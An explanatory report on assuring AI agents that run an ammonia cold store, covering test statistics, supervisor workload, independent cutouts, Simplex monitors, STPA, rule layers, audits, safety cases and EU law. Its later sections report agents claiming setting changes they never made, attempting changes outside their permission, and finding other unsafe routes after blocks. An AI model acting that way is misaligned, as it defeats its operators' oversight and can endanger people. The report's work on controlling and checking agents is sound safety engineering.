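Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same 100 cars, because the test would have to distinguish two similar rates.

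Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for one failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that no one can scientifically justify claims of more than relatively modest reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

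Combining several programs by voting does not avoid the problem. In an example by Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who concluded from this that the programs failed independently would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold.

Simulation can partly solve this problem because the agents in the cold store make decisions slowly. If each calls its model once a minute and a call takes five seconds, a simulated plant can run 12 times faster than a real one. A hundred copies would cover 300,000 hours in about ten days, using 54 million model calls. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can be tested this way. But the resulting failure rate is for the simulated plant, and it is useful only if rare events happen there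 as often and in the same combinations as in the real one.

The same concern applies to hours in a real plant. If the cold store has a condenser out of service for 40 hours a year, a year without failures provides only 40 hours of evidence about running without that condenser. For those conditions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40 per hour, or about one failure every 13 hours.

Pooling records from several sites helps only if the sites have similar conditions. An engineer described how 100 driverless cars could build up a million miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers in the comparison. Similarly, records from nineteen cold stores that have a spare condenser reveal little about a store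 that lacks one. Sites that share a vendor are also not fully independent, because one bad update could affect them all on the same night.

An update weakens the record even if it causes no failure, because the earlier hours were logged on a different system. Reid and colleagues point out that even a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively creates a different agent. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, one plant can collect at most about 4,400 hours on each version. Even a record with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above one in 1,460 hours, or about one every two months. The old record is still a reason to expect good performance, but its hours can't be counted in the 3/n formula. After an update, the operator should at least repeat the fault tests and a period of shadow mode.

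Repairs have a similar effect. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that predict a program's reliability from its history of failures and repairs. For one program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the reliability target for aircraft would have taken about 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain when driverless cars go into public use. They recommend pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence arrives. The stage of limited authority applies the same idea to a plant, but it relies on supervisors to catch what earlier tests missed.

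### Whether supervisors can keep up

Suppose six agents each send 40 approval requests an hour, and a careful review takes 90 seconds. Each hour of operation then creates 6 × 40 × 90 = 21,600 seconds, or six hours, of review. Six people doing nothing else would fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time never clears a backlog. Eight people would each be busy 75% of the time. The average can also hide a dangerous peak, as when Waymo's cars all requested help during the power cut.

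An alarm can't wait in a queue the way a request to start a compressor usually can. In the cold store, the pressure reached its limit about four minutes after the extra compressors began starting. A supervisor who finished three reviews before looking at the alarm would be half a minute too late.

Even when there are enough supervisors, their reviews can become careless through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop forming an independent view. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are sound, a supervisor who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will rarely notice the habit. Reid and colleagues add that repeated approvals cause fatigue, and that people who only approve may gradually lose the skill to judge requests.

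The operator can measure this with seeded errors, which are bad requests that testers secretly place among the real ones. The gateway to the controllers must block a seeded command even if the supervisor approves it. Testers can invent the errors or replay near misses from the plant's records, after experts with plenty of time have agreed on the right answer. Some seeded errors should look correct in isolation. For example, an agent might ask to start two compressors because the pressure is normal, when another agent closed a condenser two hours earlier. If supervisors miss that one, the reason may be that their screen doesn't show the valves.

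Seeded errors should be rare, because frequent ones make supervisors more alert than they would be in ordinary work. A supervisor who reviews 40 requests an hour sees 320 in an eight-hour shift, so one seeded error per shift would be hard to anticipate. If the supervisor catches 27 of the 30 errors seeded over 30 shifts, the measured detection rate is 90%, although the true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. Pooling results from several supervisors gives a more precise rate for the team, but one person who approves everything could go unnoticed.

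Repeating the measurement at 15, 25 and 35 requests an hour would show where detection begins to fall, and the operator can set the load limit below that point. Reid and colleagues recommend also tracking how long requests wait, how long each review takes and how often supervisors refuse requests. If review time falls from 90 seconds to 10 while the requests stay equally difficult, the supervisors are probably no longer checking them. When the load passes the limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more supervisors.

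The operator can also reduce the load by letting software approve low-risk, reversible actions, but has to judge each action's risk in combination with other actions. Closing a condenser's valves is reversible and was safe at nine o'clock, so a simple rule would have approved it, and might have approved the compressors too.

Supervisors also need practice in stopping the system. In the simulator, testers can start the extra compressors without warning during a normal queue of requests and measure how long the supervisor takes to stop them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished task, including the points where they could have intervened. They also recommend reserving some decisions for people. The cold store's staff could schedule the compressors themselves one day a week so that they can still run the plant when the agents are switched off.

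## Engineering analysis: safety limits that do not depend on the agents

Testing alone cannot show that the cold store's agents will almost never overload a condenser, because a year of running rules out only fairly high failure rates. The owners can, however, analyse the high-pressure cutout, which has one sensor, one fixed limit and one action. Engineers know how such parts fail. If the cutout keeps the pressure within bounds whatever the agents command, the owners can base much of their safety claim on it and show that a pipe will not burst without explaining the agents' decisions. Aramco and Yokogawa kept the interlocks at Fadhili for a similar purpose.

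The argument works only if people know the hazard, can measure it in time, can bring the plant to a safe state, and keep the mechanism independent of the agents.

### Four conditions for relying on a cutout

The cutout deals with one hazard, high pressure between the compressors and the condensers. If the maintenance agent closes the valves at both ends of a pipe full of liquid ammonia, the liquid expands as it warms and can burst the pipe, even with every compressor off. The cutout can't prevent this, so an engineer has to anticipate it and fit a relief valve. Missing a hazard when specifying protection is common in conventional plants too. IEC (2022), the body that publishes the main international standards for electrical safety systems, cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 44% of them, the primary cause was the specification, meaning that people had described the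 required protection wrongly or left part of it out.

Pressure is easy to measure early enough to act. The cold store took about four minutes to reach its limit, and a pressure switch acts within seconds. An ammonia detector responds only after gas has escaped, so it can start fans and sound an alarm but can't prevent the leak.

The cold store also has a convenient safe state. Stopped compressors cannot raise the pressure any further, and frozen food stays frozen for hours.

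The cutout can easily lose its independence by accident. It has its own sensor, but a small valve may connect that sensor to the main pipe. If the maintenance agent can close this valve, it can leave the sensor reading the old pressure while the pressure in the pipe rises. The cutout would also lose its independence if the owners replaced its switch with a program on a controller that the agents can change.

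### The Simplex architecture

A cutout can only stop the plant. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) describes a way to keep a system running under a simpler controller. This design, called the Simplex architecture, combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

In the cold store, the agents would be the untrusted controller. The trusted fallback could be a conventional program that runs one compressor and sets the condenser fans to full speed. A monitor would decide which of them controls the plant:

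1. The sensors send their readings to the agents and the fallback, and each proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state that the agents' command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor lets the agents' command through. Otherwise the fallback takes control.
4. The fallback stays in control until the plant has settled, and only then can the agents resume.

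The switching rule in step 3 has to act before the plant reaches its limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable states, where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the limit is 16 bar, a pressure of 15.9 bar is admissible, but it isn't recoverable if the pressure is rising too quickly for the fallback to keep it within the limit.

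If the pressure can rise by at most 2 bar a minute and the fallback needs up to a minute to stop the rise, the recoverable region ends at 14 bar. If the monitor checks the plant every 15 seconds, the pressure could rise by 0.5 bar between checks, so the fallback has to take over at 13.5 bar. These figures would differ with both condensers open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this as a constraint on the whole approach, because the switching rule can be only as good as the engineers' description of what the fallback can recover from.

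The monitor can accept a command from the agents even if nobody can determine whether the command is correct, provided that the resulting state is still safe. Sha makes this point in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, and one of his examples is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Engineers can certify the pump even though nobody can verify the patient's decisions, because the pump has to remain safe whatever the patient does. The same argument can apply to an opaque agent.

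Sha lists three properties engineers need to verify. Faults in the untrusted part must not corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design covers only faults in the complex controller. If all the programs share an operating system and it crashes, the fallback may stop too. To avoid this, *S3A* (2012) moved the fallback and the monitor to a separate chip.

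### Safety functions and integrity levels

The cutout is much simpler than a full Simplex system because its monitor compares one measurement with one limit and its fallback is to stop. This makes it easier to analyse, but it acts later and interrupts refrigeration. A plant can have both, with a fallback controller that takes over at 13.5 bar and a cutout that acts at 16 bar.

Under the general standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, engineers specify what a safety function like the cutout does and how reliably it must do it. In an example from IEC, a valve has to open within two seconds when a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function has to make the dangerous event 150 times less frequent.

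For functions that rarely have to act, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average probability that the function does not work when the plant needs it. For functions that act often or continuously, engineers can use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The standards divide both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, set out:

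| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A level applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the switch that stops the motors, so a highly rated sensor is not enough on its own. These figures complement a Simplex proof, which can show that the switching logic is correct but not how often a sensor fails.

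### What happens when the agents trip the cutout often

Suppose that the pressure reaches the limit once every two years and that the cutout has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. The frequency of dangerous events is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD:

0.5 demands a year × 0.005 = 0.0025 dangerous events a year

That is one event every 400 years. If the agents trip the cutout twenty times a year, the same multiplication gives 0.1 events a year, or one every ten years. This second estimate is less reliable, because multiplying by the PFD of 0.005 is a good approximation only when demands are rare compared with tests. IEC 61511 defines low demand as at most one demand a year.

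The reason is that a cutout often fails silently. Its contacts may stick, for example, and nobody notices until someone tests it or the pressure gets too high. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. A PFD of 0.005 therefore corresponds to 0.01 faults a year, because 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. With a demand about every 18 days, the pressure would almost always get too high between a fault and the next annual test. Dangerous events would then occur nearly as often as faults, about 0.01 a year or one a century, provided that staff repair the cutout after its first failure.

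With the same cutout, the owners would thus have about four times as many dangerous events as they had calculated. Its failure rate of 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 failures per million hours, is in the SIL 1 range, while its PFD was in the SIL 2 range.

Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 permits either measure above one demand a year but does not explain how to choose between them. The choice can change the requirement. To keep dangerous events at 0.0025 a year with twenty demands, the cold store would need a SIL 3 cutout by the PFD calculation but a SIL 2 cutout by the hourly one. Even at SIL 2, the standard requires the hardware of a high-demand function, but not of a low-demand one, to keep working after one fault, so a single switch might no longer be enough.

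More frequent testing is one remedy, but it is hard to fit into normal operation and causes wear. In an example by Lundteigen and colleagues, when demands on a gas system's safety function rise from two to twenty a year, its required probability of failure on demand falls from 0.005 to 0.0005. Staff would then have to test it about 36 times a year instead of about four. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests, though a faulty safety function would still fail when the plant needed it.

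The quality of the agents therefore still matters, even though the mechanism does not depend on them. Frequent trips also spoil food, wear out compressors and give staff a reason to raise the limit or bypass the switch.

### When stopping is dangerous

A vehicle in traffic has no safe state as simple as the cold store's. Waymo's cars blocked emergency vehicles when they stopped during the power cut in San Francisco. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests a system for enforcing rules on agents against traffic violations that include stopping in the fast lane because of an obstacle. A better fallback would drive the vehicle to the side of the road, but it would have to recognise lanes and other vehicles, which would make it much harder to verify than a switch.

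An aircraft's fallback controller has to keep it flying. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a complex normal controller and a simpler second one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler fallback, Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground using a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

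That manoeuvre may not suit several aircraft close together, because one could climb into another. Instead of proving in advance that a fallback is safe, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks during operation. They report that their method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even when the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still need a reliable model of how the aircraft move, and road traffic is harder to model than flight.

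A power grid is harder still, because when an overloaded line disconnects itself, its power flows through other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. This can cause a blackout even if every line's protection works as intended.

### Limits that hold separately and fail together

Agents can cause the same kind of problem without any equipment fault. For example, ten cold stores might share a cable that can carry 4,000 kilowatts, with each store's scheduling agent limited to 500 kilowatts. If the electricity price dropped and all ten agents started their compressors, the stores could together draw 5,000 kilowatts and overload the cable, even though each agent stayed within its limit.

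A limit of 400 kilowatts per store would prevent this, but a store could not use the capacity that its neighbours left free. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) generalises this solution. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees, and together the contracts imply a limit on the whole system. If a component is about to break its contract, a trusted controller takes over from its advanced one. This works for the cable because engineers know that the total load is the sum of the stores' loads. Engineers would have to discover less obvious interactions before they could write contracts to cover them.

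Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas published its handbook in 2018. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, STPA addresses accidents among components that each work "as designed". Analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers and what they control. They then start from a loss, identify the hazard that could lead to it and the commands that could cause that hazard, and derive constraints from those commands.

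In the cold store, one loss is an injury from escaping ammonia. A hazard that could lead to it is that the compressors deliver more heat than the open condensers can remove. The analysts then consider four ways in which a command could contribute to that hazard:

| Problem with the command | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives it when it is dangerous | Compressor 2 starts while a condenser is closed | Refuse any start that exceeds the capacity of the open condensers |
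| No one gives it when the plant needs it | The fans stay slow after a condenser closes | Set the fans to full speed whenever a condenser closes |
| It comes at the wrong moment | Compressor 2 starts while the valves are still closing | Count a condenser as closed from the moment of the command |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Extra chilling continues into a repair | Close no condenser until the extra compressors have stopped |

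The constraint in the top row is the one missing from the agents' instructions. The analysts could find it without knowing why an agent would start a compressor, so they do not need to inspect the agents' logic. STPA also shortens the search, because asking four questions about each of the three agents' 60 kinds of action gives 240 questions per hazard, compared with 1,200 pairs of actions. The analysts still have to consider the state of the plant for each question, and a single question may take a day to answer.

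STPA is laborious, and its results depend on the analysts' picture of the system. The analysis may miss a route that is not in their diagram, such as one agent asking another to close a valve. Constraints on the equipment itself are safer in this respect because they apply regardless of which agent sends the command or how it came to send it. Some analysts now use language models to speed up the work, but a model that overlooks a hazard can leave the plant unprotected. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore applies STPA to such a tool and derives 29 principles for its design and use.

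### Official advice on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published advice on adding AI to it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies' reason is that such AI is unreliable, partly because it tends to invent plausible but false information.

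For the cold store, this means no agent should decide when the cutout acts, change its limit or switch it off. The advice does not forbid agents from scheduling compressors, but the agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them. The scheduling agent starts compressors without asking anyone, so the owners would need a good reason for not following that recommendation.

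CISA and its partners also advise operators to:

- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- add the new ways in which an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures;
- send data out of the control network for AI to use, instead of giving AI lasting access to that network.

An operator that strictly followed the last of these could use agents for advice but would need another route for their commands. The document is voluntary and reflects the judgement of security agencies, but it gives no failure rates or test results. Its main warning is consistent with the engineering argument, which relies on a mechanism simple enough to analyse.

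### Rules between the agents and the machines

The owners can have software check each command before it reaches the controllers, so that the cutout has to act less often. In AgentSpec, a rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, the software checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't.

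In tests with ten categories of hazardous household task, Wang and colleagues found that these rules prevented every hazardous action. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, people had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the result shows that software can enforce a good rule but not that designers will think of every rule they need. In driving tests, rules written by people prevented violations in all eight scenarios, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in five.

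In *PowerLens* (2026), which uses agents to manage a phone's battery, checks reduced the rate of violations from 17% to 0.59%. The remaining violations came from new combinations of settings that the rules did not cover, which is also how the cold store failed.

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent does its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results in which software intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents found another unsafe route after the software blocked the direct one. *Soteria* (2026) reports no rule violations in five runs of an airline customer-service test, but its agents completed only about half of the tasks.

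Rules can also block too much. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks. The checks refused 43 actions in an airline test and 66 in a retail test, and a language model acting as judge found that the policy permitted 21 and 36 of them, respectively. The judge may have been wrong in some cases, but staff at a plant where checks refused so many legitimate commands would be tempted to remove them.

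Most of these results come from offices, phones and simulations. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A separate layer of software checked that the agent was allowed to change the setting, that the new value and the size of the change were within limits, and that no person had recently adjusted the plant. If the command passed, the software wrote the new value, read it back and recorded the result.

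The agents reached their target in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen would have changed a setting outside the agent's permission, and the other ten exceeded a limit on how much the setting could change. The blocked commands were not necessarily dangerous, because the researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setting they could change. In 11 cases, an agent tried to adjust the chilled-water temperature, which it had no permission to change, even though the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting it together with the permitted setting.

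The agents' reports were much less reliable than the safety layer's record. In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had not made. In one run, an agent issued no command for over three hours but reported five changes during that time. For four of them, it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. Joo and Kim conclude that agents' commands need a check that does not depend on the agents.

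A layer like this could bring the cold store's cutout back into the low-demand range. If it stopped 19 of the 20 overloads a year, the cutout would have to act only once a year, the most that IEC 61511 allows for low demand. The owners would first have to show that the layer stops that many, which it could do only with a rule that connects the compressors to the condensers.

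## Independent review: audits, safety cases and legal duties

The cold store's owners can collect logs, test results and an analysis of the cutout, but all this evidence comes from them or their suppliers. The owners have paid for the agents and want them to work. The people who wrote the agents' instructions are also badly placed to notice what those instructions leave out. An audit addresses both problems because someone who did not build or run the system examines it and its records against stated criteria.

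An auditor uses the results of tests, which show how the agents behave in situations a tester chose, and of monitoring, which shows how they behave in situations that happened to arise. The auditor also checks that the tests covered the right situations, that the records are genuine and that someone responded to the alarms. Certification formally declares that a system met a published standard. It helps buyers who will never read an audit report, but it covers only the standard's requirements. For example, the cold store could hold a valid certificate for its logging and still have no rule connecting the compressors to the condensers.

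### Internal, customer and third-party review

An engineer from another of the company's plants could do the review. They would know ammonia refrigeration, could see every document and would cost little, but would work for the same company as the people under review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, says internal audit departments are too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

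In a customer review, a buyer examines its supplier. The cold store's owners could examine the model's vendor, and a food company that keeps stock there could examine the owners. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommend writing audit requirements into vendor contracts and tracking each finding until it is closed. A single cold store will struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

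A third-party auditor is supposed to have no stake in either side, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say payment should not depend on the result, but note that an auditor may still hope for more work from a satisfied client. They also propose waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, a strict separation between auditing and consulting and, for the more demanding audits, payment from someone other than the audited company.

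Not every system needs outside review. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which concerns AI in finance, recommends it when a company lacks the expertise or independence to review the system itself, or when the system has substantial autonomy or affects critical operations. AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard for agents and benefits from demand for outside assessments, so its advice isn't neutral. But the criteria are reasonable, and the cold store meets the one for autonomy because its scheduling agent starts compressors without anyone's approval.

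### What each kind of access reveals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort audits by the type of access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information such as documents, program code, training data and the developer's own test results.

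An auditor with only black-box access to the cold store's agents could run them in a simulator, close a condenser and watch three compressors start. This would prove that a fault exists, but agents that pass such tests could still have faults that appear only in situations the auditor did not think to try.

An auditor may find the same fault faster by reading the two agents' instructions side by side and noticing the missing rule, without running anything. Casper and colleagues add that auditors who know what a developer has already tested can spend their time on what remains untested.

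White-box access lets an auditor search for failures systematically. Instead of guessing, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the model towards a dangerous output. Further training can bring out abilities that the vendor suppressed but did not remove. An auditor can also check what information the model holds internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no program can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of inoffensive answers.

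*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, does not depend on how that system works inside, and is easy to repeat. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither denies that stronger access can reveal more. For the cold store, the auditor should probably start with the operator's documents and the behaviour of all three agents together, because the missing rule is not in the vendor's model. White-box access to that model could still expose a hidden tendency in each agent.

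Vendors object that deeper access could leak trade secrets, or weights that criminals might misuse. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of reply:

- **Technical.** The vendor runs the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so the auditor gets the results but cannot copy the weights. The auditor can develop the analyses on a mock model first.
- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room at the vendor's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms.
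- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as they do for financial auditors. A vendor's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

The technical safeguards are the least mature. Some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Brundage and colleagues report that trials of secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only small systems that were not in production. Even when access is secure, vendors have a reason to refuse it, because an audit may uncover weaknesses that damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits.

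### Assurance levels for AI developers

Because two audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust a finding:

| Level | Length | What the auditor uses | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to one system, some internal documents, and company statements taken largely on trust | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
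| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, logs, interviews, and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

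They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

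The proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other companies' models, such as the cold store's owners. It still matters to them because Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The owners could not afford that audit, but the vendor could pay for it once and share the conclusions with all its customers. At AAL-1, a conclusion might be that a three-week evaluation found no sign of a particular dangerous ability. The owners would still have to establish how the model behaves with their valves and compressors.

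### What AIUC-1 requires of agents

The AIUC-1 standard is closer to the operator's problem because it applies to agents in use. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, across six areas that include security, reliability and accountability. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* by BSI, a British standards company, certification combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with an audit of policies and procedures, which BSI carries out.

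AIUC explains how the controls on tools would apply to a company whose agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The company restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the rate or value of its transactions and records each tool call. The company may also require human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its task.

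The cold store's agents might pass all of this, because on the morning of the shutdown they used only approved tools, for permitted purposes and within their limits. AIUC says an assessment should cover the complete system, including interactions between agents, but the tester could find the fault only if the system under test included a model of the refrigeration plant.

The evidence an assessor accepts matters as much as the wording of a control. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces AIUC-1's mandatory logging control and lists a screenshot of logging code or settings as typical evidence. Such a screenshot would show that the cold store's owners had set up a log, but not that the log had recorded the valve closing at nine o'clock.

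### Auditing the cold store

The auditor first records what is under review, which here is the three agents with model 4.2 and version 17 of their instructions, the gateway, the controllers, the cutout and the risk of an ammonia release. The auditor also lists the criteria, such as that every command has a valid authority and that no agent can alter the cutout. The auditor records the versions again at the end, because if the vendor updates the model during the audit, the findings no longer describe one system.

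Next the auditor samples commands and traces each one from the agent's inputs to the plant's response. Each must match the protected recorder's log at the gateway. If the auditor finds no flaws in a random sample of 150 commands, the true share of flawed commands is probably below 2%.

A random sample is a poor way to find dangerous combinations. If a condenser is out of service for 40 hours a year and commands arrive at a steady rate, only about one command in 220 comes from those hours, and a sample of 150 has an even chance of containing none of them. The auditor should also examine every command from those 40 hours and from any other unusual state of the plant.

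The auditor then reconstructs the pressure rise from the raw records before reading the owners' account of it. If the records are adequate, an outsider should be able to find the missing check on the condensers without help. Any difference between the two accounts needs an explanation. The auditor also checks what staff did afterwards, since they may have added the missing rule or only raised the cutout's limit to avoid another shutdown.

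For the fault test, suppose the owners report that the agents passed all 60 runs with a drifting pressure sensor. The auditor repeats the test ten times with a different rate of drift, in case someone tuned the agents to the original one. If the agents failed one run in five, they would pass all ten only 11% of the time, but if they failed one in twenty, they would do so 60% of the time. The repeat test can therefore expose a badly wrong result but can't confirm the owners' figure.

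Last, the auditor arrives during a night shift and asks the supervisor on duty to stop the agents. The supervisor must know how, have the authority to do it without calling a manager, and succeed within the few minutes available when pressure rises. The agents' accounts must stop working too, or commands already in the queue could still reach the valves. The auditor should check the supervisor's authority especially carefully, because OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an early alert.

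### A safety case and its weakest link

An audit lists findings, but the owners still need a reason to believe the plant is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. It divides a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Driverless vehicles provide a precedent. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products written mainly by Philip Koopman and first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case and have it assessed independently. The standard lists topics the safety case must address, but sets no number of test miles or required failure rate. It also requires the developer to measure whether the claims still hold once the vehicles are in use. This approach suits systems with parts that nobody can fully inspect, although UL 4600 predates agents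 built on language models.

The top claim for the cold store might be that, with the audited versions, the agents' commands will cause a dangerous ammonia release no more than once in 100 years on average. Six claims would support it:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts have listed every way the agents' commands could release ammonia | Hazard analysis, incident records, review by an outside refrigeration engineer |
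| 2 | The pressure reaches the cutout's limit at most once a year | Simulations, shadow mode, a period of limited authority |
| 3 | The cutout fails at most once in 200 demands | Annual tests, failure data for its parts |
| 4 | The agents cannot disable or alter the cutout | Wiring drawings, lists of accounts, an attempt by the auditor |
| 5 | Protection against the other listed hazards fails at most once in 200 years | Relief valves and their inspection records |
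| 6 | The agents in use are the ones that the owners tested | Version records, notices from the vendor |

Claims 2 and 3 together allow one dangerous overpressure in 200 years (1 × 0.005 a year). Claim 5 allows one other release in 200 years, for a total of one in 100 years. The argument does not depend on why an agent gives a command.

The evidence for claim 2 looks weak. If the cutout never acts in 300 simulated months, it probably acts less than 0.12 times a year in the simulation, but six months without a trip in the real plant rule out only rates above six a year. But an error here would do limited damage, because with this cutout even constant trips would lead to only about one dangerous overpressure a century, bringing the total to one release in about 67 years. Staff would also notice the error, because they can count the trips.

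Claim 1 is the weakest. If the analysts have overlooked a hazard, none of the numbers include it, and counting trips will not reveal it. The owners could estimate how many hazards are missing by having two teams list hazards separately and then comparing the lists. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 23, and a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24, so about one is missing. This estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. If both teams trained with the same handbook or used the same language model, more hazards may be missing.

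### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles bear directly on an operator's evidence:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks.
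- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

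Six months is short for machinery, since a bad repair in spring may cause an accident the following winter.

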